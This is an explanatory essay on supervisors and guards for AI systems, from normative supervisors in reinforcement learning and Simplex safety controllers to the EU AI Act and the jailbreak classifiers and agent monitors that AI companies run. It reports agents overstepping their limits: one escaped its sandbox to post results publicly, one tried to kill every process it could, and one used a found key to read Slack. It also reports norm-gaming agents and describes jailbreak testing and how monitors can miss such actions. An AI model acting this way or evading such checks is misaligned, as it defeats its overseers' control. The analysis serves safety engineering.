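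Training also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. If an agent has already failed to do what it should, this method can penalise the second-best action as much as the worst one. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) proposes counting violations to widen the range of norms an agent can learn. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts restraining bolts, a technique from safe reinforcement learning, to penalise violations. In case studies, the adapted bolts handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties with time limits. According to an AIhub article about a later version, the penalties in the earlier version needed tuning by trial and error, and the agent needed retraining whenever the norms changed. The later version addresses these problems by treating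 each norm as a separate objective.

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) supervise agents at design time. One of their algorithms checks whether a trained policy has the right obligations, and another modifies the policy to meet them.

### Where the norms come from

In all the Pac-Man experiments, the researchers wrote the norms by hand. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, Alcaraz (2026) criticises Neufeld's method for needing so much expert knowledge. Alcaraz still takes the basic norms as given, but gets their exceptions from "avatars", models of the people and organisations with a stake in the agent's behaviour.

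In one example, a self-driving taxi is subject to a rule against stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar contributes the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which creates an exception. The police avatar contributes another, that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the exception and restores the rule. If arguments defeat each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie. The taxi receives a penalty for each violation and learns to avoid violations before it pursues fares.

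Somebody must still write the avatars' arguments, so Alcaraz also presents ARIA, an algorithm that extracts exceptions from records of behaviour. This would save experts much work, but people's behaviour does not always show what the rules should allow. If most drivers in the records speed on empty roads, ARIA might learn that an empty road is an exception to the speed limit. Someone should review the exceptions before an agent trains on them, and ARIA makes this easier by presenting them as a graph of arguments.

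Alcaraz also identifies norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms. For example, a taxi that may speed when its passenger is late might learn to waste time until the exception applies. The Pac-Man variant that allowed more ghosts after the first gave the agent a similar incentive.

After training, the operator can remove the avatars to keep the stakeholders' information private, and can reconnect them to investigate an accident. Without them, the deployed taxi would have no supervisor checking its actions as it drives. Neufeld's results are a reason to keep one, since penalties in training never eliminated violations in either maze.

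### What the supervisor can justify

The normative supervisor is much more accountable than the agent it controls. The prover can show which facts and rules led to each ruling, while the agent's policy provides only numerical estimates. Whenever no permitted move exists, the logs record the position and available moves. Neufeld and colleagues used these logs to revise the rules.

The supervisor also offers stronger assurance, because its designers can prove that the rules are consistent and find every position in which they leave no permitted move. The power-pellet accident shows the limit of such proofs, which cover only the game as the designers described it. The supervisor is only partly independent of the program it checks. Poor training cannot corrupt the rules, but the supervisor, like Arkin's governor, uses the same information about the world as the program, although in Pac-Man, at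 least, that information is perfect.

The supervisor is more capable than the agent only in a narrow sense. It can distinguish forbidden moves from permitted ones, which an agent trained only on the score never learned to do, but it cannot plan a route that avoids trouble. It also has no understanding of ethical words beyond the definitions it is given. In the small maze, Neufeld replaced the ban on eating ghosts with a duty to be benevolent at all times. The norms stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. This "benevolent" Pac-Man faced the same restrictions as the vegan one. It could have kept a ghost cornered for the whole game without breaking its duty, because no norm prohibited it.

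## Guards in safety-critical machines

The normative supervisor was much simpler than the agent it checked, so its designers could prove things about it. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants deliberately let a complex component do the work and give a simple one the power to overrule it. A well-known software version of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting such systems from malware, describes the principle behind Simplex as "using simplicity to control complexity".

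### The worker and the guard

A Simplex system normally runs the machine with a complex controller, which may contain a neural network and doesn't have to be proven safe. The system also has a safety controller, which performs less well but has been verified by engineers. In every control cycle, a decision module checks whether the machine would stay safe if it carried out the complex controller's command. If not, the module switches control to the safety controller.

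A driverless cart, for example, might run on a track that ends at a wall. Its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, so at 20 metres per second it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the cart travels another 2 metres between checks. Assuming the cart doesn't speed up between checks, the module must brake while at least 42 metres remain. At 30 metres per second, the figure is 93 metres. This calculation takes a few lines of code and works whatever the complex controller does. Most machines have more variables than speed and distance. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a method in which engineers calculate an ellipsoid of safe states, and any controller may run the machine as long as the machine's state stays inside the ellipsoid.

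Fighter jets such as the F-16 carry a guard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It predicts the aircraft's path and takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its safety controller is a single preset manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. The system cannot fight or navigate, and doesn't need those abilities to prevent a crash.

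The guard needs stronger assurance than the worker because the guard can still prevent an accident if the worker fails, but nothing catches a failure of the guard. Aviation guidelines, for example, grade software by how much assurance it needs, with Level A the highest. They suggest that a Level A system can consist of a Level C working component and a Level A monitor.

Besides saving money, this allows the use of workers that could never reach the top level themselves. An airliner's catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Engineers normally supplement testing with a detailed understanding of the design, which they can't yet get for a neural network. With a guard in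 place, they can also replace the complex controller without repeating the guard's proof. A more capable controller can't shorten the cart's braking distance, so the Etzionis' comparison with a circuit breaker works better here than it does for a chatbot.

The guard has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the complex controller, safety controller and decision module share an operating system and it crashes, the guard may stop too. *S3A* describes one remedy, which is to put the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip.

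In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the safety controller with checks made while the system runs, so the strong assurance has to come from those checks. In one case study, neural networks control a group of F-16s and occasionally issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

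### One channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculate how much reliability a simple second system adds. Their work grew out of the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

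Two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 will both fail on one in a million only if their failures are independent. But some demands are harder than others for any design, which makes joint failures more likely. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each channel still fails on one demand in 1,000, but both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

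Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the second channel can fail at all, instead of how often it fails. They call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Let *a* be the chance that the first channel fails on a random demand, and *b* the chance that the second is imperfect. Then

chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ *a* × *b*

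The proof is short:

1. A perfect second channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the first channel fails and the second is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect second channel fails whenever the first one does.
3. Imperfection is a fixed property of the second channel and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Learning that the channel has a flaw somewhere therefore gives no information about whether the first channel will fail today, and the two chances can be multiplied.

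If *a* is one in 1,000 and *b* is one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000. This is an average that reflects the engineers' uncertainty about whether the second channel is perfect. There is a 99% chance that it is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that it is flawed. In the worst case, a flawed second channel adds no protection, and the plant fails on one demand in 1,000 for as long as it operates.

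The result assumes that either channel can make the plant safe by itself and that "critical failure" covers the right events. It also treats *a* and *b* as known, when in practice assessors estimate them, and a single mistake could make both estimates wrong. For example, if the engineers misunderstood what the plant requires, both channels could contain the same error. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for the chance of a fault common to both:

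chance of failure ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *b*

With *C* at one in 100,000 and the other values as before, the bound is about two in 100,000. If the engineers improve both *a* and *b* to one in 10,000, the product of *a* and *b* falls to one in 100 million, but the bound stays just above one in 100,000 because of *C*. Improving the guard further would barely lower the bound unless the engineers also reduce the faults it may share with the worker.

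Nobody would believe that 100,000 lines of code contain no faults. For a short program, engineers can specify exactly what it must do and use a machine-checked proof to show that it does so in every case, including those a test might miss. Some doubt remains, because the specification or the proof tools may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible that a program built this way has a chance of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A single failure in final testing disproves the claim of perfection, and the engineers must then replace the whole channel.

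By this standard, the classifiers that guard language models are known to be imperfect, since their makers publish miss rates. That makes *b* equal to 1, so the bound is no better than it would be with no guard. The classifiers may still prevent a lot of harm, but this theorem can't show how much. To find out, someone has to measure how often they miss the outputs on which the model goes wrong. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a classifier that misses one violation in twenty is not close to perfect.

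### When a false alarm is dangerous

At Sizewell either channel can also shut down the reactor needlessly, so adding the second creates a new source of false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby include this cost in their analysis of aircraft monitors, which watch a working component and raise an alarm if it seems to have failed. The risk over a given time is at most

cost of a miss × (*M*₁ + *F* × *P*₁) + cost of a false alarm × (*M*₂ + *G* × *P*₂)

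*F* is the rate at which the working component fails, and *P*₁ is the chance that the monitor is imperfect at catching those failures. *P*₂ is the chance that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding false alarms, and *G* is the rate at which such a monitor raises them. *M*₁ and *M*₂ cover faults in shared parts, such as sensors.

A reliable worker reduces misses by leaving the monitor fewer failures to catch, but it doesn't reduce false alarms. A *P*₁ of one in 1,000 is therefore already very useful. If false alarms have serious consequences, *P*₂ may have to be one in a million, unless extensive testing shows that *G* is also small.

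A guard's false alarms can be very dangerous. In May 1997 an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, went into a succession of stalls. As specified, its monitoring software treated any roll reading above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the data connection, on the assumption that the connection was faulty. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

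Avoiding false alarms can also weaken a guard. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks had plenty of fuel. A separate unit checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms, since the main computers had better data. The condition made the guard depend on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby would instead monitor how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

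In both cases, the designers chose a measurable property to stand in for the danger. Because such a property tracks the danger better in some cases than in others, Littlewood and Rushby argue that it can be reliable but never perfect. A proof that the monitor detects the property doesn't help if the property is badly chosen.

A chatbot's false alarms are usually just annoying, but some could do harm. For example, a parent whose child is coughing in the bathroom might ask which cleaning products produce a toxic gas when mixed, and a chemistry classifier might block the answer.

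### Guards that have to see

The cart's guard needs only speed and distance, which ordinary instruments can measure. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard can work without AI and engineers can assure it by conventional methods. An example is a drone that must stay within a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, regardless of the AI's commands.

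A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to recognise and locate pedestrians, which generally requires machine learning. Like Arkin's governor, a guard that relies on the machine's perception will miss whatever the machine misses. Engineers can give the guard its own sensors and perception software. This probably helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish that the two perception systems will fail independently, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

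In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and it never correctly predicted her path. A simpler guard could have checked only whether something was in the car's way, without classifying it.

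Automatic emergency braking works roughly like this, and some versions use no machine learning, but it covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which current braking systems had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at intersections. Abrupt braking is also unpleasant for passengers and can be dangerous in traffic.

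Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several layers, as nuclear plants do. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a cardboard box on the road. Its main system recognises the box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake can't tell a box from a rock, so it would stop the car sharply at the last moment. A second AI system, added between these two, looks only for obstacles. It detects the box earlier than the brake would and changes lanes just in case.

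This middle layer can do more than the emergency brake but has much weaker assurance. That is acceptable because it only has to make emergency stops rare, while the claim that the car is safe depends on the brake. The argument fails if the brake can't handle every serious danger, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that its coverage needs careful justification in a car. They suggest several simple backups, each for particular conditions such as city traffic or highways, and an assured detector to choose between them.

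### Limits on flight and limits on speech

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a chatbot can usually stop safely by not answering, but it lacks a simple test for when to stop. By contrast, instruments can measure whether an aircraft is within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and angles at which it can fly safely, and those limits don't depend on why the pilot is flying.

"Do not cause harm by speech" can't be specified as tightly, because harm also depends on who reads the words and what they do with them. Advice to take two more tablets may help one reader and kill another. Whether an explanation of a chemical reaction does harm can depend on what somebody does with it a month later. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers can predict the hazards of a system with one function, but for a general-purpose model they would have to consider everything people might use it for.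 The guard may also need AI to understand the situation. If a model's data leave out race, for example, a guard checking for racial bias may need machine learning to infer race.

Engineers could prove that a filter blocks every answer containing a phrase on a list, but the list would still be a poor guide to harm, much as a fast roll was a poor sign of a faulty connection on Flight 903. An attacker who called a reagent a "food flavoring" would get past the filter.

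Some parts of the problem allow tight rules. A medical-advice service doesn't need to discuss chemical weapons, so its makers can restrict the topics it handles. Conventional software can sometimes check a schedule or a piece of code written by a model, regardless of how the model produced it. An agent's access to files and servers can have limits as definite as those on a drone's airspace. But none of these methods can determine whether a fluent answer to an open question will hurt its reader.

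### Safety components in EU law

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Some guards fall into this class because they are "safety components". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* changed the definition of that term in July 2026.

Article 3(14) defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property. The Omnibus adds that a part performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines that purpose.

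*EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, calls this a narrower test. The first half of the definition is narrower, but the second half still applies whatever purpose the provider declares, so a company can't escape the duties by describing a system as a convenience if its failure would endanger someone.

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I and those laws require a third party to assess the product. An AI system that is itself such a product is also high-risk. Annex III separately lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

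These rules can put heavier duties on a guard than on the system it works alongside. A lift might have two AI systems, one that predicts where people will be waiting and sends the lift there, and another that uses a camera to stop the doors from closing on anyone. The first is not a safety component, because the new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as efficiency. The second is a safety component, and it is high-risk if the lift requires third-party assessment.

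The difference depends on the danger, though, not on which system supervises the other. If a failure of the supervised system could injure someone, the new Article 6(1b) makes that system a safety component too. The amended articles don't specify whether to judge that danger with the guard working or without it. If it is judged with the guard working, a manufacturer could hold the supervised system to a lower standard, as the aviation guidelines allow. Otherwise, the same duties apply to both systems.

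The Act does not cover a guard that contains no AI, such as the cart's few lines of arithmetic, although ordinary product-safety law still does. The Act's extra duties therefore apply to guards that use AI, which Bloomfield and Rushby find hardest to assure.

The Act mostly leaves the detailed requirements for cars and aircraft to those industries' own laws. The Omnibus does the same for machinery, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

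The Omnibus also postpones the duties for high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products under Annex I. A company that has put a model of system on the market by the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives the maker of an old guard a reason not to improve it, since a major improvement could end the exemption.

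A filter on a general-purpose chatbot could fit the definition in Article 3(14) if its maker intends it to prevent injuries, for example by blocking instructions for making nerve gas. But the filter normally wouldn't be high-risk, because the chatbot is not a product under the Annex I laws and doesn't run critical infrastructure. A filter against insults usually wouldn't fit the definition, which concerns health and safety. If a company sold the chatbot as a medical device that needed third-party assessment, both the chatbot and its filter for dangerous doses would probably be high-risk.

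The Omnibus deals with filters more directly in two new bans, one on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans also cover a system built for other purposes if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce such material and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, list prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A provider can therefore sell a model capable of producing the material if its filter is good enough, or change the model itself by cleaning the training data or training it to refuse.

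## Supervisors that AI companies run over language models

Nobody can prove that a filter will stop every dangerous answer from a chatbot, so the companies that run such filters train them on examples and then measure how often they fail. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues described Anthropic's method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). They set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that make it answer almost any forbidden question in a given field. They considered these more dangerous than an occasional bad answer because an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed help with many separate steps, and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

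### From a constitution to a classifier

The constitution for these classifiers has a harmful half and a harmless half. For chemical weapons, the harmful half includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless half includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the harmless half essential for limiting false alarms. They turn the constitution into a classifier as follows:

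1. A language model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests that cover both halves.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks.
4. The helpful model reads descriptions of known attacks and invents new ones, which the researchers add to the examples.
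5. The researchers mix in harmless text that they collected from contractors, and train language models to tell the two kinds apart.

Updating the classifier for a new danger is quick, because someone only has to edit the constitution and run the steps again. But the classifier learns from the examples, not the rules themselves. If the helpful model misapplies a rule when it writes the examples, the classifier will probably learn the same mistake.

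In the 2025 system, an input classifier reads the user's text before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Training a classifier to judge unfinished text is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to describe a nerve agent. If training counts every token equally, the classifier learns to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm, although the paragraph is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on the next version, describes a solution for its probe, the small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.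 It gives each token *t* a weight in training:

*w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ) / (sum of e^(*z*) over all the tokens)

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's harm score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a block. A token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of a token with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give low scores to a harmful answer's opening paragraph with almost no penalty, as long as it gives high scores to the harmful part. In a harmless answer, any token with a high score gets most of the weight, so training penalises false alarms heavily.

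### What the 2025 tests measured

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people, through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, to find a universal jailbreak for rewards of up to $15,000. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of what a useful answer would contain.

Anthropic estimates that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six questions answered.

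One report did appear to succeed. The researchers found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the software around it let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, which was too much of the answer. A company therefore has to test the whole supervisor, including the software that blocks answers.

The prototype refused far more requests than the versions that followed it. The researchers then trained classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests that included unfamiliar jailbreaks, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic to Anthropic's chatbot and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

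These impressive results come from two different systems. The one that withstood thousands of hours of human attack blocked too much for ordinary use, and the evidence for the usable one comes from automated tests. The human test is harder to pass because a person who fails can study the refusal and try something else.

### What changed in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the previous generation with three designs that read each question together with its answer. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

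| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious breaches found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
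| A probe, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the probe adds almost no computation, because it reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. In Anthropic's final design, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

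The evidence that the new design is harder to break is weaker. At the previous generation's breach rate, testers would have found about four breaches in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. Two equally strong systems would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in seven. The four designs also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Testers did attack the final design for about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is good evidence that breaking it takes considerable effort. Such supervisors can still be beaten. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table.

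The reduction in false alarms is also smaller than the paper suggests. It compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of almost seven-eighths. But its table gives the previous generation a rate of 0.073%, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. The final step, which saved so much computation, raised refusals slightly from 0.036%. Anthropic measured the 0.05% in December 2025 by running the classifiers on real traffic without acting on their verdicts. The figure counts every query they flagged, including any they flagged correctly, so the rate of false alarms could be lower.

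### Changing the model instead of stopping it

These classifiers can stop an answer but can't improve it. In September 2026, Adam Lowet, a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers, and Mark Kurzeja, an independent researcher, proposed a gentler response in *Constitutional Adapters*. Their adapter is a small set of extra numbers that shifts how a model behaves, and an operator can strengthen or weaken the shift while the model is running.

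They begin with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of the values it wants its models to have, which is a much broader document than a classifier's list of forbidden chemistry. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents that show an AI acting on those values, some of them conversations in which it gives difficult advice and others short stories. The researchers trained one adapter on these documents. They trained a second on documents about careful work that said nothing about values, and subtracted it from the first:

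new weights = *W* + *α*(*C* − *K*)

*W* stands for the model's original weights, *C* for the changes learned from the constitution and *K* for the changes learned from the documents about careful work. The subtraction removes whatever the model would learn from any synthetic documents of this kind, such as their style. The multiplier *α* sets the strength.

The adapter is not an ethical supervisor, because it judges nothing and cannot block or report anything, but a supervisor could use one. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a monitor could raise *α* when a user keeps attempting jailbreaks, so that the model becomes more cautious but stays available for harmless requests.

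The researchers tested the idea on open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The adapters raised the main test model's rate of resisting multi-message attacks by about 30 percentage points, although the documents contained no jailbreaks. At the same adapter strength, refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points. Those requests came from benchmarks designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so the increase would be much smaller in ordinary traffic. The result still suggests that an operator should not leave the adapter on for everyone. The researchers compared adapters with written instructions and with a simpler way of making a model refuse, but not with classifiers.

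### A classifier that reads the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier that receives a written policy along with the text it has to judge, whereas a constitutional classifier doesn't receive its constitution when it judges a message. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. A video game forum might give it a policy on posts about cheating, while a shopping site might give it one on fake reviews. If the forum later decides to allow jokes about cheating, a moderator can add a sentence to the policy without retraining the model. The model does only the judging part of a supervisor's job. The developer decides what happens after a verdict, and other software does any blocking.

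OpenAI developed this approach for its own use in a tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts on how a policy applies. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with a stricter policy and relaxes the policy as it learns more about the risks. The tool is expensive to run, and in some launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI saves money by using small classifiers to find messages on the topic and sending only those to Safety Reasoner.

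OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard tests how well these models apply several policies at once. A model gets credit for a text only if it is right about every policy:

| Model | Texts judged correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
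| gpt-oss, larger version, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss, smaller version, without the extra training | 32.1% |

The scores look poor partly because the test is strict. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score only 47%. The table is more useful for comparing models. Training on the task raised the smaller model's score by more than 11 points, enough to match GPT-5 Thinking, a generally far more capable model. Making the model larger without that training added less than half a point. Skill at applying a policy therefore seems to depend more on training on the task than on size, at least among these models.

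OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled texts can be more accurate than a model that reads the policy. Anthropic's method is therefore probably better for a stable and serious danger such as chemical weapons. A written policy suits a new problem for which nobody has collected examples.

A developer can also read the model's reasoning, which makes its verdicts easier to challenge than a classifier's score. But OpenAI warns that the model may make up parts of this reasoning, including rules that aren't in the policy. Moderators who rely on the reasoning to explain why they deleted a post should first check that the policy contains the rule it cites.

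### Who receives the false alarms

A low average rate of false alarms can hide a high rate for a few people. Suppose that one query in 100 concerns chemistry or biology, and that every false alarm falls on one of those queries. If the average rate is 0.05%, the supervisor blocks 5% of harmless questions in those subjects. A toxicologist might then be blocked every day, though people who never ask about those subjects would not be blocked by mistake at all.

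Some evidence suggests that false alarms cluster in this way. For its comparisons, Anthropic set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that, at this setting, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but it gives no figure for the difference. Anthropic's early safeguards for Fable 5 are a clearer example because they blocked nearly all biology questions and left most other subjects alone.

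There is even less published evidence on how these supervisors perform across languages and social groups. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages by having it answer exam questions rather than judge posts. At its highest setting, the larger version answered 85% correctly in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. A model that understands Yoruba less well will probably also judge Yoruba posts less well, but the exam can't show whether it would block too many or too few. OpenAI's test for social bias also measures how the model answers questions about people, not how it judges what different groups write.

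The scores that OpenAI does report for classification don't separate false alarms from misses either. On a public set of moderation examples, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard have an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision (*P*, the share of flags that are right) and recall (*R*, the share of violations caught):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a classifier's precision and recall are both 83%, about one flag in six is wrong. A classifier with 75% precision and 93% recall has nearly the same F1, but one in four of its flags is wrong. The share of wrong flags would be higher on live traffic, where violations are rarer.

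Companies also treat some users differently on purpose. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This could reduce harm from people who repeatedly try to misuse the model. But if OpenAI flags a security researcher by mistake, the model could refuse dozens of that person's legitimate requests, and those refusals would barely affect an average over all users.

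### Watching an agent's whole session

A chatbot's supervisor can usually find the danger in a single exchange. With an agent, each step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence has a result the user would never have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model designed to work alone for long periods. During a test on a public coding benchmark, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub.

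OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like this one. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and it built a monitor that reads the entire session as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user set. If it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the model's actions and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

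This arrangement gives the final decision to the person who wants the task finished. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests, so some of OpenAI's staff may well let the model continue without much scrutiny. A rare pause might get more attention than a routine permission request, but only if the monitor raises few false alarms. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

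To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the missed ones were all of low severity, but it gives no catch rate. One missed action is hard to call minor. The model found that its commands had frozen and tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, and nothing happened only because the command timed out. OpenAI seems to have rated severity by the result instead of the action, but a supervisor meant to prevent harm should get no credit when a timeout happens to prevent it.

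### What happens after an alert

OpenAI now monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, whether the model is working for customers or inside the company, including during training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor reads the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and their results. Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't use them to persuade it. OpenAI has a good reason for including them, because when a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it did so deliberately. But a supervisor that relies on the agent's own account is less independent of the agent.

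The monitor grades what it finds from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers behaviour that seems to be part of a larger plan against the interests of the people in charge. Inside OpenAI, the system also gives each problem a priority. Problems with the highest priority trigger an alert to the security team, and people can then stop the work.

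Before the launch, OpenAI estimated how often alerts would occur by having Astra redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulated environment. The monitor flagged 34 of them at level 3 and none at level 4. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 flags at level 3. In one of the tasks flagged for Astra, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

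The monitor also gave level 1 or 2 to 13.6% of Astra's tasks, or about 7,400. No security team could investigate that many, so the software that sorts the alerts matters almost as much as the monitor that raises them. According to OpenAI, only false alarms and artificial tests have ever triggered level 4. The people on call may therefore assume that the first real level 4 alert is another mistake.

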